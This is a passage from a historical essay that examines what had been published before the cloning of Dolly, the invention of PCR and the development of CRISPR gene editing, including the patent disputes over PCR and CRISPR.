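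### Sheep and cattle

Steen Willadsen, a Danish veterinarian working in Cambridge, reported live cloned lambs in 1986, less than two years after such cloning was called "impossible". He fused cells from embryos of 8 to 16 cells with unfertilised eggs. *Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells* (Wilmut, Schnieke and colleagues, 1997), the paper that announced Dolly, suggests why the unfertilised egg mattered. After fertilisation, the substances that reprogramme a nucleus may move into the egg's own nuclei, so removing those nuclei would remove the substances too.

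Others soon cloned cattle, pigs and rabbits from embryo cells, and companies in North America tried to sell the technique to cattle breeders. According to Galli and Lazzari, interest faded because each embryo supplied only 20 to 30 usable cells and nobody could tell what sort of cow it would have become. Breeders would much rather copy a cow whose milk yield they already knew, so there was a commercial reason to want cloning from adults.

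Wilmut wanted to use cloning for genetic engineering. His institute's predecessor had lost half its budget in the 1980s, and *Between mice and sheep* (García-Sancho and Myelnikov, 2019) describes how it turned to engineering sheep that would produce medicines in their milk. Injecting genes into fertilised eggs was haphazard. If researchers could clone from cells growing in a dish, they could alter thousands of cells, pick the ones with the right change and make sheep from those. Wilmut saw a way to do this in 1987, when a colleague in a Dublin bar told him that Willadsen had cloned calves using nuclei from blastocysts. Someone watching for the cloning of adults would have had to look in papers about livestock cell culture, whose authors mostly had other aims.

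In 1994 Michelle Sims and Neal First reported four calves cloned from inner cell mass cells kept in culture for up to 28 days. They had placed 34 embryos in cows, a success rate of about 12%. But the cells grew very slowly, if at all, and Campbell, Alberio and colleagues judge in *Cloning* that they were of limited use. Campbell had meanwhile been studying how the stages of the donor cell and the egg affect each other, and in 1993 and 1994 published results on how to match them.

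### March 1996

On 7 March 1996 Campbell, Wilmut and two colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had cloned sheep from an established line of cultured cells. The cells came from a nine-day-old embryo, and the team had grown them in culture, moving them to fresh dishes 6 to 13 times, about once a week. Campbell and colleagues later noted that the cells were making proteins typical of specialised cells, so they were no longer the all-purpose cells of an early embryo.

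Before the transfer, the team starved the cells by reducing the serum in their culture medium. This made them quiescent, meaning they stopped growing and dividing. All the nuclei therefore entered the eggs in the same state, with their DNA not yet copied. The team suggested that quiescence might also loosen the packing of the DNA and make reprogramming easier, though they had no direct evidence for this.

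*Bidding Bye-Bye to the Black Sheep?* (Adler, 1996) reports that the team transferred 244 nuclei, 34 of the resulting embryos developed far enough to use, and five lambs were born. Only two of the lambs, Megan and Morag, lived beyond their first days or weeks. They were born in the summer of 1995, more than half a year before outsiders learned of them.

*Nature* published a commentary by Solter, who had co-written the "impossible" sentence twelve years earlier. He told Adler that the success was "cause for celebration" and that it opened the door to cloning mammals from adult cells. George Seidel, who worked on livestock reproduction at Colorado State University, said that many laboratories had tried for years to clone livestock from cell lines. Asked about the dead lambs, he compared the experiment to the Wright brothers' first flight, which was short but which nobody would call a failure.

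Wilmut told BioWorld, a biotechnology newsletter, that perhaps "10 or a dozen" laboratories were attempting to clone mammals and that only his could use cells that had been in culture for so long. He said his colleagues were repeating the work and "beginning to use other cell types derived from embryos". In the remarks BioWorld quoted, he did not mention adult cells. Dolly was born on 5 July after a pregnancy of 148 days, so the pregnancy began around 8 February. The embryo that became Dolly was therefore already a month old when Wilmut spoke, although the team did not scan for pregnancies until about day 60 and could not have known that it would survive.

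### Dolly's numbers

The Dolly experiment used the same procedure on three new sets of cells, taken from an embryo, a 26-day-old fetus and the udder of an adult ewe. The table also includes the 1996 result for comparison.

| Donor cells | Eggs given a new nucleus | Embryos placed in ewes | Live births | Live births per 100 eggs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo (1996 paper) | 244 | 34 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Embryo (1997 paper) | 385 | 87 | 4 | 1.0 |
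| Fetus (1997 paper) | 172 | 40 | 3 | 1.7 |
| Adult udder (1997 paper) | 277 | 29 | 1 | 0.4 |

The adult cells did worse early on. About 12% of the embryos made from them and recovered from the oviducts had developed far enough to use, compared with 39% for the new embryo cells. After that stage the numbers are too small to compare, since one lamb more or fewer would change the result.

Dolly might easily not have been born that year. If the true chance of a lamb was 1 in 277 for each egg, 277 eggs would produce no lamb about 37% of the time. Roslin would then have had another failure with adult cells to report, and might have waited until the next breeding season to try again.

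News of Dolly came out on the weekend of 22 February 1997, a few days before the paper. Some specialists doubted the claim. Wilmut and colleagues conceded that the donor cell might have been a rare, less specialised cell in the udder. The donor ewe had been pregnant, so the cell might also have come from her fetus. A year later, Wade reported in *Claim Of Cloning Adult Sheep Disputed* that nobody had repeated the experiment. Cloned mice and cattle largely settled the matter in July 1998.

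### Who was surprised?

The Roanoke Times' *Science Closes In on Human Cloning* (1997), a reprinted New York Times report, described leading researchers as shocked. One of them, the Princeton biologist Lee Silver, had to revise his forthcoming book because its first chapter called such cloning impossible. Seachrist wrote in BioWorld that after repeated failures, the idea that adult DNA had lost its power to make a new animal "approached dogma".

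This is hard to reconcile with Rossant's account, in which the frog experiments had settled the question by the early 1970s. Both accounts are probably right, because a biologist could believe that a skin cell keeps all its genes and still think that no egg could reset them in a mammal. The word "impossible" did not distinguish between these two issues. Matthew Scott, president-elect of the Society for Developmental Biology, told Travis that, given the field's history, Dolly should come as only a "mild surprise", but he said this after the event, when it was easier to say.

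Livestock researchers had less reason to be surprised. They had been cloning sheep and cattle from embryos for ten years, and in those species the egg has more time to reprogram the transferred nucleus. Neal First, the Wisconsin scientist behind the 1994 calves, told Time's *The Age of Cloning* that cloning mammals was not new, but using cells "that are not embryonic" was. Still, there is little sign that any of them expected a clone from an adult within the year. In March 1996 Seidel was looking forward to cattle cloned by the same method, and even Solter, so far as Adler quotes him, did not say when cloning from adults would happen.

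In *Book*, a 1997 review in The Independent, the reviewer recalled writing in March 1996 that cloning adult people was "just not possible", because reputable scientists had called it "a biological fantasy". That same month, Solter told Science News nearly the opposite. Some of the public's surprise seems to have come from which scientists journalists happened to ask.

### The four questions

By March 1996, the journals contained every technique that Roslin used to make Dolly. Only a successful attempt with adult cells was missing. Unlike with fission, where the decisive evidence was missing until the end, a competent rival could have read the March paper, obtained udder cells and started work.

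Spemann had stated the possibility in 1938. Solter's comment was much more useful, because he gave a particular new result as the reason to take the possibility seriously. The comment appeared four months before Dolly's birth and less than a year before the announcement, so anyone who relied on it had very little notice.

It is harder to say whether anyone had good reason to expect success soon. Since 1986 researchers had succeeded with steadily older and more specialised donor cells, which was a reason to expect progress with adult cells. It was reasonable to forecast a lamb from fetal cells within a year or two and one from adult cells within perhaps ten years. But a confident prediction of a lamb from an adult in 1996 would have gone beyond the evidence, since every earlier attempt with adult mammals had failed and even embryo cells gave only two lambs per hundred eggs. An EPO board would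 probably have considered the experiment worth trying but found no reasonable expectation of success.

The reasons for doubting that cloning was possible were weaker than they had been for fission. Physicists in 1934 had a successful theory that ruled out what Noddack suggested. Cloning's sceptics had a long run of failures but no established mechanism to explain why the failures should continue. The best-known statement of their case relied on experiments with fertilised mouse eggs.

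## What had been published before the polymerase chain reaction?

A 1971 paper from the laboratory of the chemist Har Gobind Khorana ended with a paragraph outlining how to copy a gene repeatedly in a test tube. Unlike Noddack's sentence about splitting nuclei, it included nearly all of the method. In 1983 Kary Mullis, a chemist at the Californian biotechnology company Cetus, thought of what looks like the same procedure, which became the polymerase chain reaction (PCR). Rival companies later argued before two tribunals that the 1971 paragraph had already disclosed the invention.

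### How PCR works

A DNA molecule has two strands, each a row of chemical units called bases. Each base pairs with one particular partner on the other strand, so either strand is enough to reconstruct the other. An enzyme called DNA polymerase can do this, but it can only lengthen an existing strand. It therefore needs a primer, a short piece of DNA that sticks to the strand being copied (the template) and gives the enzyme a place to start.

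PCR repeats a short cycle:

1. Heat the DNA until its two strands come apart.
2. Cool it in the presence of many copies of two primers. One primer sticks to each strand, at opposite ends of the stretch to be copied.
3. Let the polymerase extend both primers, which turns one double-stranded molecule into two.
4. Start again, with the new strands serving as templates alongside the old ones.

The last step makes the method powerful because each new strand includes the place where the other primer binds. The new strand can therefore be copied in turn, and the number of molecules doubles every round. Twenty perfect doublings turn one molecule into 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million. If the polymerase copied only the original strands, 20 rounds would produce 20 copies. Real reactions fall short of perfect doubling, but even if only half the strands were copied in each round, 20 rounds would give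 about 3,300 molecules.

Over a few rounds, doubling produces only slightly more DNA than copying just the original molecules. Starting from one molecule, two rounds of doubling give four molecules, while copying only the original gives three. A chemist who stopped there could easily miss how much DNA the reaction could make.

### The paragraph of 1971

Khorana, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the genetic code, was leading a large effort to build a short yeast gene from simple chemicals. It was the gene for alanine transfer RNA (tRNA). The synthesis was slow and would yield perhaps a few millionths of a gram, so the group wanted to use an enzyme to make more.

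Kjell Kleppe and his colleagues tested the copying step on pieces of the gene in which one strand was longer than the other. The short strand acted as a primer, and polymerase extended it to the end of the long one. They called this "repair replication" and tracked it with radioactive bases.

In the paper's closing paragraph, which the EPO Boards of Appeal quote at length in their PCR ruling, Kleppe and his colleagues proposed separating the strands of the whole gene in the presence of plenty of "the two appropriate primers". On cooling, they wrote, "one would hope to obtain two structures", each a full-length strand with a primer attached. Polymerase would complete both, producing two copies of the gene. "The whole cycle could be repeated", with fresh enzyme each time.

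They also foresaw that, when the mixture cooled, the two long strands might rejoin before the primers could attach. If changing the amount of primer did not prevent this, they would have to separate the strands physically and copy each one separately. They added that experiments were in progress.

The plan has all four steps of PCR, but the paper's experiments tested only the third. Kleppe and his colleagues also had a narrower purpose than Mullis later did. They wanted more of a gene they already had in pure form, and did not suggest picking one gene out of a mass of other DNA or detecting a trace of it.

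### The group changes its method

In 1972, a second paper from the group again suggested repeated rounds of repair, but with a single primer. One primer can copy only one of the two strands, so the product would not double with each round.

Amos Panet and Khorana returned to the subject in 1974. They mentioned unpublished work by a colleague, Ian Molineux, who had tried the two-primer scheme on short pieces of DNA. He had needed at least ten times as much primer as template, and had to add more after each cycle. Panet and Khorana did not say how many cycles he had run or what he had made, but they wrote that they had turned to another approach because of a "severe limitation" on how much new DNA this one could produce.

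In the new method, they fixed one strand to particles of cellulose, copied it, melted the copy off and spun the particles to the bottom of the tube. This was close to the fallback Kleppe had described. A reader in 1974 would reasonably have concluded that the first plan had failed.

Grant documents contain more detail, although few outsiders can have seen them. A progress report from about 1972 claimed "several fold net synthesis" from short pieces of the gene. By 1975 Khorana was reporting that the group had managed two to three rounds but could not achieve "extensive and complete replication". The method had apparently worked on a small scale before the group gave it up.

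In 1976 Alice Chien, David Edgar and John Trela at the University of Cincinnati described a polymerase, now known as Taq, from *Thermus aquaticus*, a bacterium that lives in hot springs. It worked best at about 80 °C. Kleppe's 1971 plan called for a fresh dose of enzyme in every cycle because heating destroyed the ordinary polymerase. Taq could survive the heating, so a single dose would last. Nobody seems to have connected it with Kleppe's plan before PCR was invented. Mullis's early experiments did not use Taq, but it later made PCR easy to automate.

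### Mullis's idea

At Cetus, Mullis made short pieces of DNA for other scientists, some of whom were looking for a simple test for sickle-cell anaemia and struggling to detect one gene in a small sample. He was thinking about this on a drive to his cabin in the spring of 1983 when the idea of PCR came to him. According to Cetus's later account in court, he asked the company's librarian for a computer search of the literature and concluded from the results that nobody had tried it.

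Mullis's first two experiments, that autumn, failed. A third, in December, produced a band on X-ray film so faint that he joked in his notebook that true believers could see it. Most colleagues were unimpressed. According to the EPO Boards of Appeal, Mullis later wrote that only Ron Cook, a scientist outside Cetus, shared his enthusiasm. Many people at Cetus began to believe in PCR only in November 1984, when it greatly strengthened the signal in the sickle-cell test. Cetus applied for a patent in March 1985, and its scientists published the method that December.

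### DuPont v. Cetus

The chemical company DuPont sued to invalidate Cetus's patents, and the case reached a jury in San Francisco in early 1991. DuPont relied on the 1971 and 1974 papers and on a 1972 grant application in which Khorana had set out the cycle in three numbered steps with a diagram.

Bruce Wallace, a molecular biologist at the City of Hope medical centre near Los Angeles, testified for DuPont that all three documents gave the same steps as the patent's main claim, in the same order. He said the claim was broad enough to cover just two cycles. He also told the U.S. District Court that an ordinary scientist could have carried out the process by early 1984. By then, laboratories routinely extended primers and knew how to adjust a reaction that worked badly. They could make primers on a machine or order them from a supplier.

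Cetus responded with testimony from Hamilton Smith, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on enzymes that cut DNA and had advised the company since 1980 for an annual fee. He argued that a young researcher who read Khorana's papers in order would have been discouraged (U.S. District Court, 1991). Khorana's group had proposed two routes and published data only for the second. The standard textbook on DNA replication did not mention the first route in its 1974 or 1980 editions, and neither did the laboratory manual that nearly every molecular biologist used in 1982.

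Smith also offered a reason for the failure. A single strand of a tRNA gene folds into a cloverleaf shape. The polymerase may stop at a fold, leaving an unfinished copy that lacks the place where the other primer should bind and so cannot serve as a template in the next round. Or the enzyme may skip across the fold and leave out part of the gene, which also disrupts the doubling.

DuPont's lawyer used this explanation to help his case. Under cross-examination, Smith agreed that the tRNA gene was about the worst choice for testing PCR. "That's how he missed the invention," Smith said of Khorana, and the courtroom laughed. Smith also conceded that if someone supplied conditions under which Khorana's steps worked, the result would match Cetus's claim.

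Kleppe had thought the plan might fail because the long strands would rejoin before a primer could attach, but this problem was also less serious by the 1980s. DuPont's lawyer showed Smith a paper by a researcher named Hong, who had boiled double-stranded DNA for three minutes and then chilled it almost instantly. Smith agreed that the purpose was to prevent this rejoining. Hong was sequencing DNA and had no interest in doubling it.

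Cetus's better argument was that much work remained. Smith estimated that reasonable settings for the amounts of primer, template, enzyme and magnesium, and for the times and temperatures, gave a million combinations or more. He thought that someone who knew PCR could work would persist, while someone who didn't would tend to give up after a few failures. The million is an exaggeration, because nobody would try the combinations blindly. But the adjustments Wallace called "routine" would still have tested most people's patience. Mullis needed three attempts to get a barely visible result, and he and his colleagues then needed more than a year to make the method reliable.

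At the end of February the jury upheld the patents. It gave no reasons, so the verdict shows only that DuPont did not prove its case. The jurors also had incomplete evidence about Khorana's laboratory. Khorana did not testify, and the *Jury Instructions* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 1991) told them not to speculate about why. Ruth Kleppe testified about the group's meetings, but the jurors could use her notes only to decide what people had said there, not what experiments they had done.

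### The European appeal

A similar dispute in Europe lasted until October 2003, when an EPO appeal board upheld the European patent, by then owned by Hoffmann-La Roche, and gave reasons for its decision.

The opponents first argued that PCR was not new. The board replied that the 1971 paper left it doubtful that even one cycle would work and gave no conditions for running more. One of the main claims required at least five cycles, and the other covered copying a stretch from inside a longer piece of DNA, which Khorana's group had not proposed.

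Kjell Kleppe's 1969 lecture manuscript, which the opponents used, included a graph of the radioactivity taken up by the new strands. After the first cycle, the graph showed about 4,000 counts a minute, which corresponded to two new strands for every original molecule. If the DNA had doubled again in the second cycle, there would have been six new strands and 12,000 counts a minute. The graph showed 8,000, which corresponded to only four new strands.

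This is what one would expect if the enzyme had copied only the original strands again. But the board allowed that there might be other explanations. The count would also be 8,000 if all four strands were available as templates and the enzyme copied half of them, and two cycles are too few to distinguish these possibilities. The board was therefore right that the graph fails to show doubling, but the graph does not rule it out. The board also held that the lecture was not public, because the conference restricted how people could use what they heard there.

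To judge whether the polymerase chain reaction was obvious, the EPO Boards of Appeal started from cloning in bacteria. Biologists had been inserting genes into bacteria and letting the bacteria multiply them since the 1970s, and by 1985 this was the normal way to copy DNA. Someone looking for an alternative might have found the 1971 paper, but would then have found the 1974 paper and seen that the same group had moved on. The board concluded that this person could not reasonably have expected success without further research, since specialists treated the approach "as leading nowhere".

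### Were primers too scarce?

The opponents had a more practical explanation for why Khorana's group stopped. They argued that a primer took months or even years to make in the early 1970s, so nobody could spare the large amounts that repeated cycles would use up. In their view, the idea was sound but had to wait for machines that made DNA.

The board tested this against the published figures. Kleppe's reactions contained 2 nanomoles of primer per millilitre, while a successful example in the patent used 1 nanomole per millilitre in a similar volume. He also had at least 100 times as much template as some of the patent's examples. The board concluded that the group could have performed PCR with what it had, and lacked only the *forma mentis*, the frame of mind. The group's papers on repair replication never used the word "exponential".

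Both sides had a point, because every new strand uses up one primer. At the trial in San Francisco, Smith had put Kleppe's usual template concentration at 100 to 500 nanomolar. The board's comparison used a primer concentration of 2,000 nanomolar. Even at the lowest template concentration, that is only 20 primers for each template strand, enough for four doublings. With a thousandth as much template, the same amount of primer would be enough for 14 doublings.

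The final amount of DNA would be about the same in both cases, because the supply of primer limits it. Scarce primers were therefore an obstacle for Khorana, who wanted a larger stock of a gene, but they would have mattered much less to someone who wanted to make a trace of DNA detectable. Smith thought the group's goal had hindered it by encouraging the chemists to start with plenty of template, because PCR works poorly with too much.

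### Why specialists stayed "blind"

The board found it remarkable that 14 years passed between Kleppe's paper and the patent application. The templates, primers and polymerases "had long been there", it wrote, yet specialists had remained "blind". It took the delay as further evidence that PCR was not obvious.

Researchers in the early 1970s deserve less blame for overlooking PCR. To design primers for a natural gene, a chemist needs to know the order of the bases at its ends, and good methods for reading DNA arrived only in the second half of the decade. Smith thought that PCR would have been interesting in 1970 but not of much practical use, and that people could have used it from about 1976 or 1977. By 1982 primers were readily available and suppliers sold the enzymes. Arthur Kornberg, the discoverer of DNA polymerase and a witness for DuPont, also said that PCR would have been practical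 by then. The delay that needs explaining is therefore about six years.

The method was neglected partly because people could already copy genes by cloning them in bacteria, and so had little reason to revive a technique that its inventors had dropped. Disbelief may also have contributed. Cetus told the jury that French Anderson, a pioneer of gene therapy who badly needed such a technique, had thought it impossible and at first took the 1985 paper for a mistake.

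The simplest explanation is that hardly anyone was reading the papers. Smith told the U.S. District Court that in 1984 he had not known of the 1971 or 1974 paper, and had never spoken to anyone who had. He knew roughly what Khorana was doing, but found it "somewhat boring" and was waiting for him to finish. A 1972 volume of the *Journal of Molecular Biology* consisted of papers from Khorana's group, and Smith did not think he had read any of them. He agreed that someone searching in 1984 might well have missed work from the early 1970s, because newer papers had replaced most of it.

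This weakens Smith's own argument that the papers would have discouraged a young researcher, because someone who had never heard of the method could not be put off by its abandonment. The law assumes a skilled person who has read everything, but real specialists in 1984 mostly worked from recent papers and the current manual.

Even people who knew the old work did not necessarily connect it with PCR. Molineux had tried to carry out the procedure in the 1971 paragraph, whose resemblance to PCR seems plain. But according to Cetus's lawyer, he taught PCR to his students in the 1980s without thinking of it as something he had once done, until a lawyer for DuPont came to see him. This is only one side's account.

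### The four questions

By about 1982, everything needed for PCR had been published or was on sale, including a heat-resistant enzyme that the first version did not use. Someone still had to combine the parts and find the right conditions. Cetus did this in about two years, starting with one chemist who had other duties.

In 1971, Kleppe and his colleagues described the possibility in more detail than Noddack or Spemann had described theirs. They did not mention that the number of copies would grow exponentially or what that would be useful for, which were the reasons people later cared about the method.

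Nobody had given good reason to expect success soon. The last publication on the subject, in 1974, was discouraging, and there was no series of steadily improving results like the one that led from cloning with embryo cells to Dolly. An insider reading the journals in early 1983 would have found no sign that any laboratory was working on it.

But the reasons for doubt were weak. No theory counted against the method, as one had against fission, and sceptics could not point to decades of failures, as they could with cloning. The published case against the method consisted of one group's unexplained trouble with one awkward gene. An insider who found the 1971 paragraph in 1982 and asked what had changed since then could have made a good argument for spending a few months trying again.

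## What had been published before CRISPR became a gene-editing tool?

Bacteria use a protein called Cas9 to cut up the DNA of viruses. By the autumn of 2012, several laboratories were racing to make it cut chosen genes in human and other complex cells, and six groups succeeded within a short time of each other. By contrast, hardly anyone in the early 1980s was thinking about the method that became PCR.

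Cas9 belongs to a bacterial defence system called CRISPR, after the repetitive DNA in which bacteria keep a record of past infections. Three separate surprises led from that DNA to gene editing:

1. In 2007 researchers showed that the repeats belong to an immune system.
2. In June 2012 others showed that they could programme Cas9 to cut DNA of their choice in a test tube.
3. In January 2013 the first papers reported that Cas9 could edit genes in human cells.

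An insider could have expected any one of these without expecting the next.

### How CRISPR works

A CRISPR region consists of one short sequence of DNA repeated many times, with a different sequence, called a spacer, between each pair of repeats. The repeats average 31 DNA letters and the spacers 36 (Marraffini and Sontheimer, 2010, *CRISPR interference*). The spacers come from viruses and from plasmids, which are small pieces of DNA that bacteria pass to one another. Genes beside the repeats, called *cas* genes, encode the proteins that CRISPR needs to function.

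The defence has three stages:

1. When a new virus infects the cell, the cell inserts a piece of the virus's DNA into the CRISPR region as a new spacer.
2. The cell copies the region into a long strand of RNA, a close chemical relative of DNA, and cuts it into short guides with one spacer each.
3. Each guide leads one or more Cas proteins to any matching DNA, which they destroy.

Many bacteria need a group of proteins for the third stage, but some need only Cas9. Cas9 carries the guide and a second piece of RNA, called tracrRNA, and first attaches to a short DNA sequence called the protospacer-adjacent motif (PAM). In the most widely used version of Cas9, the PAM is any letter followed by two Gs. If the 20 letters next to the PAM match the guide, Cas9 cuts both strands of the DNA.

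A researcher can aim Cas9 at another gene by changing only those 20 letters. There are 4<sup>20</sup>, or about 1.1 trillion, possible 20-letter sequences, and the human genome has about 3 billion letters, so the 20 letters usually pick out a single place. There are exceptions because genomes contain many repeated sequences and Cas9 tolerates some mismatches. Two Gs in a row occur by chance about once in every 16 positions on each strand, so almost every gene contains a place to cut.

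Cas9 only makes the cut. The cell then repairs its DNA, often with small errors that disable the gene. If researchers supply a piece of DNA with the sequence they want, the cell may copy that into the gap instead.

The first surprise did not depend on whether CRISPR destroyed DNA or something else. The second required only that Cas9 cut bare DNA in a test tube. The third required a bacterial protein and its RNA to reach the nucleus of a far more complicated cell and work on DNA wound tightly around proteins (chromatin).

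### Eighteen years of unexplained repeats

Yoshizumi Ishino and his colleagues in Japan published the first CRISPR sequence in 1987. While reading a gene in the gut bacterium *E. coli*, they found a 29-letter sequence repeated at regular intervals just beyond the gene, but they did not know what the repeats were for.

In the early 1990s Francisco Mojica, a doctoral student in Spain, found similar repeats in a microbe that lives in very salty water. *The CRISPR-Cas System and Clinical Applications of CRISPR-Based Gene Editing in Hematology* (Kansal, 2024) recounts that Mojica searched the older literature by hand and found the Japanese paper. Because microbes have small genomes, he reasoned that a feature found in such distant relatives must do something important.

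Other researchers found a use for the repeats without knowing their purpose. Strains of the tuberculosis bacterium differ in their spacers, and laboratories routinely used these differences to tell strains apart for a decade before anyone worked out where spacers came from. *On the Origin of CRISPR Cas* (2019) describes how the practice spread rapidly during the 1990s.

Mojica and his colleagues compared about 4,500 spacers with databases of known DNA and found 88 that resembled a known sequence. Forty-seven matched viruses, 10 matched plasmids, and the other 31 matched chromosomal DNA with no direct link to anything foreign. Mojica had also found a spacer that matched a virus to which the microbe carrying it was resistant.

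Prominent journals rejected the paper, and it came out in a lesser-known one in February 2005. In March a French group studying the plague bacterium published similar findings. In August another French group, led by Alexander Bolotin, did the same for *Streptococcus thermophilus*, which dairies use to ferment milk. Bolotin's group also noticed the signal now called the PAM and a gene for a large protein, now called Cas9, that looked as if it could cut DNA.

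The rejections probably mattered less than they now seem to, because anyone who followed microbiology would have come across the same idea twice more within six months. Caution was still reasonable, since only 2% of the spacers matched anything. Marraffini and Sontheimer later explained that scientists had sequenced only a tiny share of the world's viruses, and that the proportion of matches rose when they compared spacers with viruses from the same habitat. A match also showed only where a spacer had come from, and a bacterium might carry viral DNA without gaining any protection from it.

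Rodolphe Barrangou and his colleagues showed in 2007 that CRISPR protects bacteria against viruses. They exposed *S. thermophilus* to viruses and found that the survivors had gained spacers matching the viruses' DNA. Adding a spacer made bacteria resistant, and deleting it made them vulnerable again. Resistance also disappeared when the team disabled the gene now called *cas9*.

By late 2005, a reader of the literature had good reason to think that CRISPR was probably a bacterial immune system. Three groups had reached this idea by studying different bacteria, and testing it required little more than bacteria, viruses and DNA sequencing.

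### DNA or RNA?

The immune system might still have been useless for editing genes. In a mechanism called RNA interference, plant and animal cells use short RNAs to find and destroy the RNA working copies of genes. This silences a gene for a while but leaves the gene itself intact. After a detailed study of the *cas* genes, researchers proposed that CRISPR worked in much the same way. If CRISPR had also targeted RNA, it would have given biologists another way to silence genes but would not have let them cut the genes themselves.

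In 2008 Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer tested whether CRISPR targets DNA or RNA. They used a skin bacterium with a spacer that matched a gene on certain plasmids. When one bacterium passes such a plasmid to another, only the sender needs that gene's RNA. CRISPR in the receiving cell still blocked the transfer, so it could hardly have been working by destroying RNA in the sender.

They then inserted a self-splicing intron, a stretch of DNA whose RNA copy cuts itself out, into the target. The plasmid's DNA no longer matched the spacer, but the spliced RNA still did. CRISPR did not block this plasmid, which meant that it was recognising DNA rather than RNA.

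Their paper ended with the remark that destroying DNA at any chosen site could be very useful, especially if the system worked outside bacteria and archaea, the other large group of microbes without a nucleus. Golkar (2020), in *CRISPR*, credits the pair with seeing that it might work in eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as yeast, plants and animals. The remark appeared four years before the first papers on CRISPR in human cells. It was better grounded than Noddack's sentence about atomic nuclei breaking up, because it followed from an experiment on what CRISPR attacks.

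The same year, another group gave *E. coli* guides designed to match the virus lambda, and the bacteria resisted it. So by the end of 2008 biologists had aimed CRISPR at a target they had chosen, though only inside bacteria and with proteins other than Cas9.

In their March 2010 review, Marraffini and Sontheimer were more cautious about uses. They described typing tuberculosis strains and breeding virus-resistant dairy bacteria that companies would not have to label as genetically modified. Other applications, they wrote, "await further development to determine their plausibility". One CRISPR system could cut RNA at a chosen site in a test tube, and this might extend to DNA "if other crRNP complexes are proven to have DNA endonuclease activity", meaning if another combination of guide and Cas proteins turned out to cut DNA. They did not discuss editing the genes of plants or animals.

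They also did not single out Cas9. Biologists had identified 45 families of Cas proteins, and Cas3 was the leading candidate for the protein that destroyed DNA in *E. coli*. Cas9, then called Csn1, appeared in the review only as a name in a list of subtypes. A specialist who had correctly guessed that CRISPR would become a gene-cutting tool could easily have spent the next two years following the wrong protein.

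### Cas9 comes into focus

Later in 2010, Sylvain Moineau's laboratory in Quebec met the condition in the review. Josiane Garneau, the first author, and her colleagues showed that CRISPR in *S. thermophilus*, of the type that relies on Cas9, cut both strands of viral and plasmid DNA at a precise position, three letters from the PAM.

Two papers in 2011 supplied most of what was still missing. The microbiologist Emmanuelle Charpentier and her colleagues had been mapping the small RNAs of *Streptococcus pyogenes* and had found an unfamiliar one, tracrRNA. In March 2011 Elitza Deltcheva, Charpentier and others reported that the bacterium needs tracrRNA to cut its long CRISPR RNA into guides. Then Rimantas Sapranauskas and colleagues in Virginijus Siksnys's laboratory in Vilnius moved the whole CRISPR system from *S. thermophilus* into a distant relative, *E. coli*, where it protected the bacteria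 against plasmids. Cas9 was the only one of the system's proteins needed for this protection.

A reader at the end of 2011 therefore knew that a single protein, Cas9, did the cutting, that a short guide RNA directed it to its target, and that the system could work in a different species of bacterium. Researchers knew that tracrRNA helped make the guide RNAs, but nobody had reported that Cas9 also requires tracrRNA to cut. A biochemist who mixed only Cas9, guide RNA and DNA in a tube would have seen no cutting, and might well have concluded that other proteins were necessary.

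Specialists did not publicly treat a gene-editing tool as imminent. *RNA-guided genetic silencing systems in bacteria and archaea*, a review co-written by the Berkeley biochemist Jennifer Doudna, appeared in *Nature* in February 2012. According to its abstract, the benefit of understanding how bacteria find and destroy foreign DNA would be new insight into how RNA silences genes. But Doudna had begun working with Charpentier after they met at a conference in 2011, so the review may reflect what her group was ready to publish more than what it hoped for.

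Four months later, on 28 June 2012, Jinek, Chylinski and colleagues published the result of that collaboration in *A Programmable Dual-RNA–Guided DNA Endonuclease in Adaptive Bacterial Immunity*. They found that Cas9 needed both RNAs to cut DNA. They joined the two into one molecule, the single guide RNA, and used it to make Cas9 cut sequences they had chosen. They noted that this might make genome editing possible. In September, Giedrius Gasiunas and others in Siksnys's laboratory independently published similar findings on DNA cutting by Cas9.

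### Why gene editors were ready

Specialists in gene editing already knew what a programmable DNA cutter was for, because they had two, zinc-finger nucleases and TALENs. Each is a protein with one part that recognises a particular DNA sequence and another that cuts. Experiments with them had shown that a cut in the right place would lead an animal or plant cell to change its own gene, so half of what gene editing required was established before Cas9.

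They were laborious to use because, as Golkar notes, every new target required a newly designed protein. With Cas9 the protein stays the same, and a laboratory can order a new guide RNA as easily as a PCR primer. Anyone who had spent months building a zinc-finger protein would have seen this advantage at once.

At least one of them acted before June 2012. Feng Zhang of the Broad Institute in Massachusetts had helped develop TALENs, and in the later patent dispute his side relied on a grant document of 12 January 2012 that described CRISPR components. So an insider could already find the published evidence strong enough to start work. But outsiders could not read the grant document, and Zhang's early attempts seem to have gone badly. *The Decision on Priority* (Noonan, 2026) cites a brief in which Zhang's opponents quote members of his laboratory saying that the experiments "all failed". They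 chose those quotations to show that Zhang needed the single guide RNA, which he learned of from Marraffini on 26 June, two days before it was published.

### Would it work in human cells?

After June 2012 the remaining question was whether Cas9 would work in eukaryotic cells. According to the patent office's findings, Zhang's team had made it work in them by 5 October, 99 days after the test-tube result appeared. In January 2013 Le Cong, Zhang and colleagues reported editing genes in human cells, as did Prashant Mali, George Church and colleagues separately.

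The University of California, the University of Vienna and Charpentier ("California" from here on) have fought the Broad Institute, Harvard and MIT ("Broad") over who owns the use of CRISPR in eukaryotic cells. California argued that this use was obvious once its scientists had published the test-tube result. Broad argued that success had been unpredictable. The US patent office's appeal board sided with Broad, and in 2018 a federal appeals court upheld the board's finding that a skilled person would have had no reasonable expectation of success.

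Noonan quotes the evidence at length. Dana Carroll, a pioneer of zinc-finger nucleases who later served as California's expert, wrote in 2012 that there was "no guarantee" that Cas9 would work on chromatin, and that the only way to find out was to try it. Another report quoted Doudna on her "many frustrations" with human cells. The board also listed differences between eukaryotic cells and bacteria, including temperature, acidity, salt content, chromatin and protein folding. Other bacterial systems that biologists had tried to move into eukaryotic cells had worked poorly or needed a special strategy.

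Some of this evidence is weaker than it sounds. The board wrote that it failed to see how "no guarantee" could indicate an expectation of success, but hardly any experiment comes with a guarantee, and the legal test does not require one. Most of the listed differences would apply to any bacterial protein, yet the cutting part of zinc-finger nucleases and TALENs comes from a bacterium and works well in human cells. A reader of journals in 2012 would not have known about Doudna's frustrations in her laboratory.

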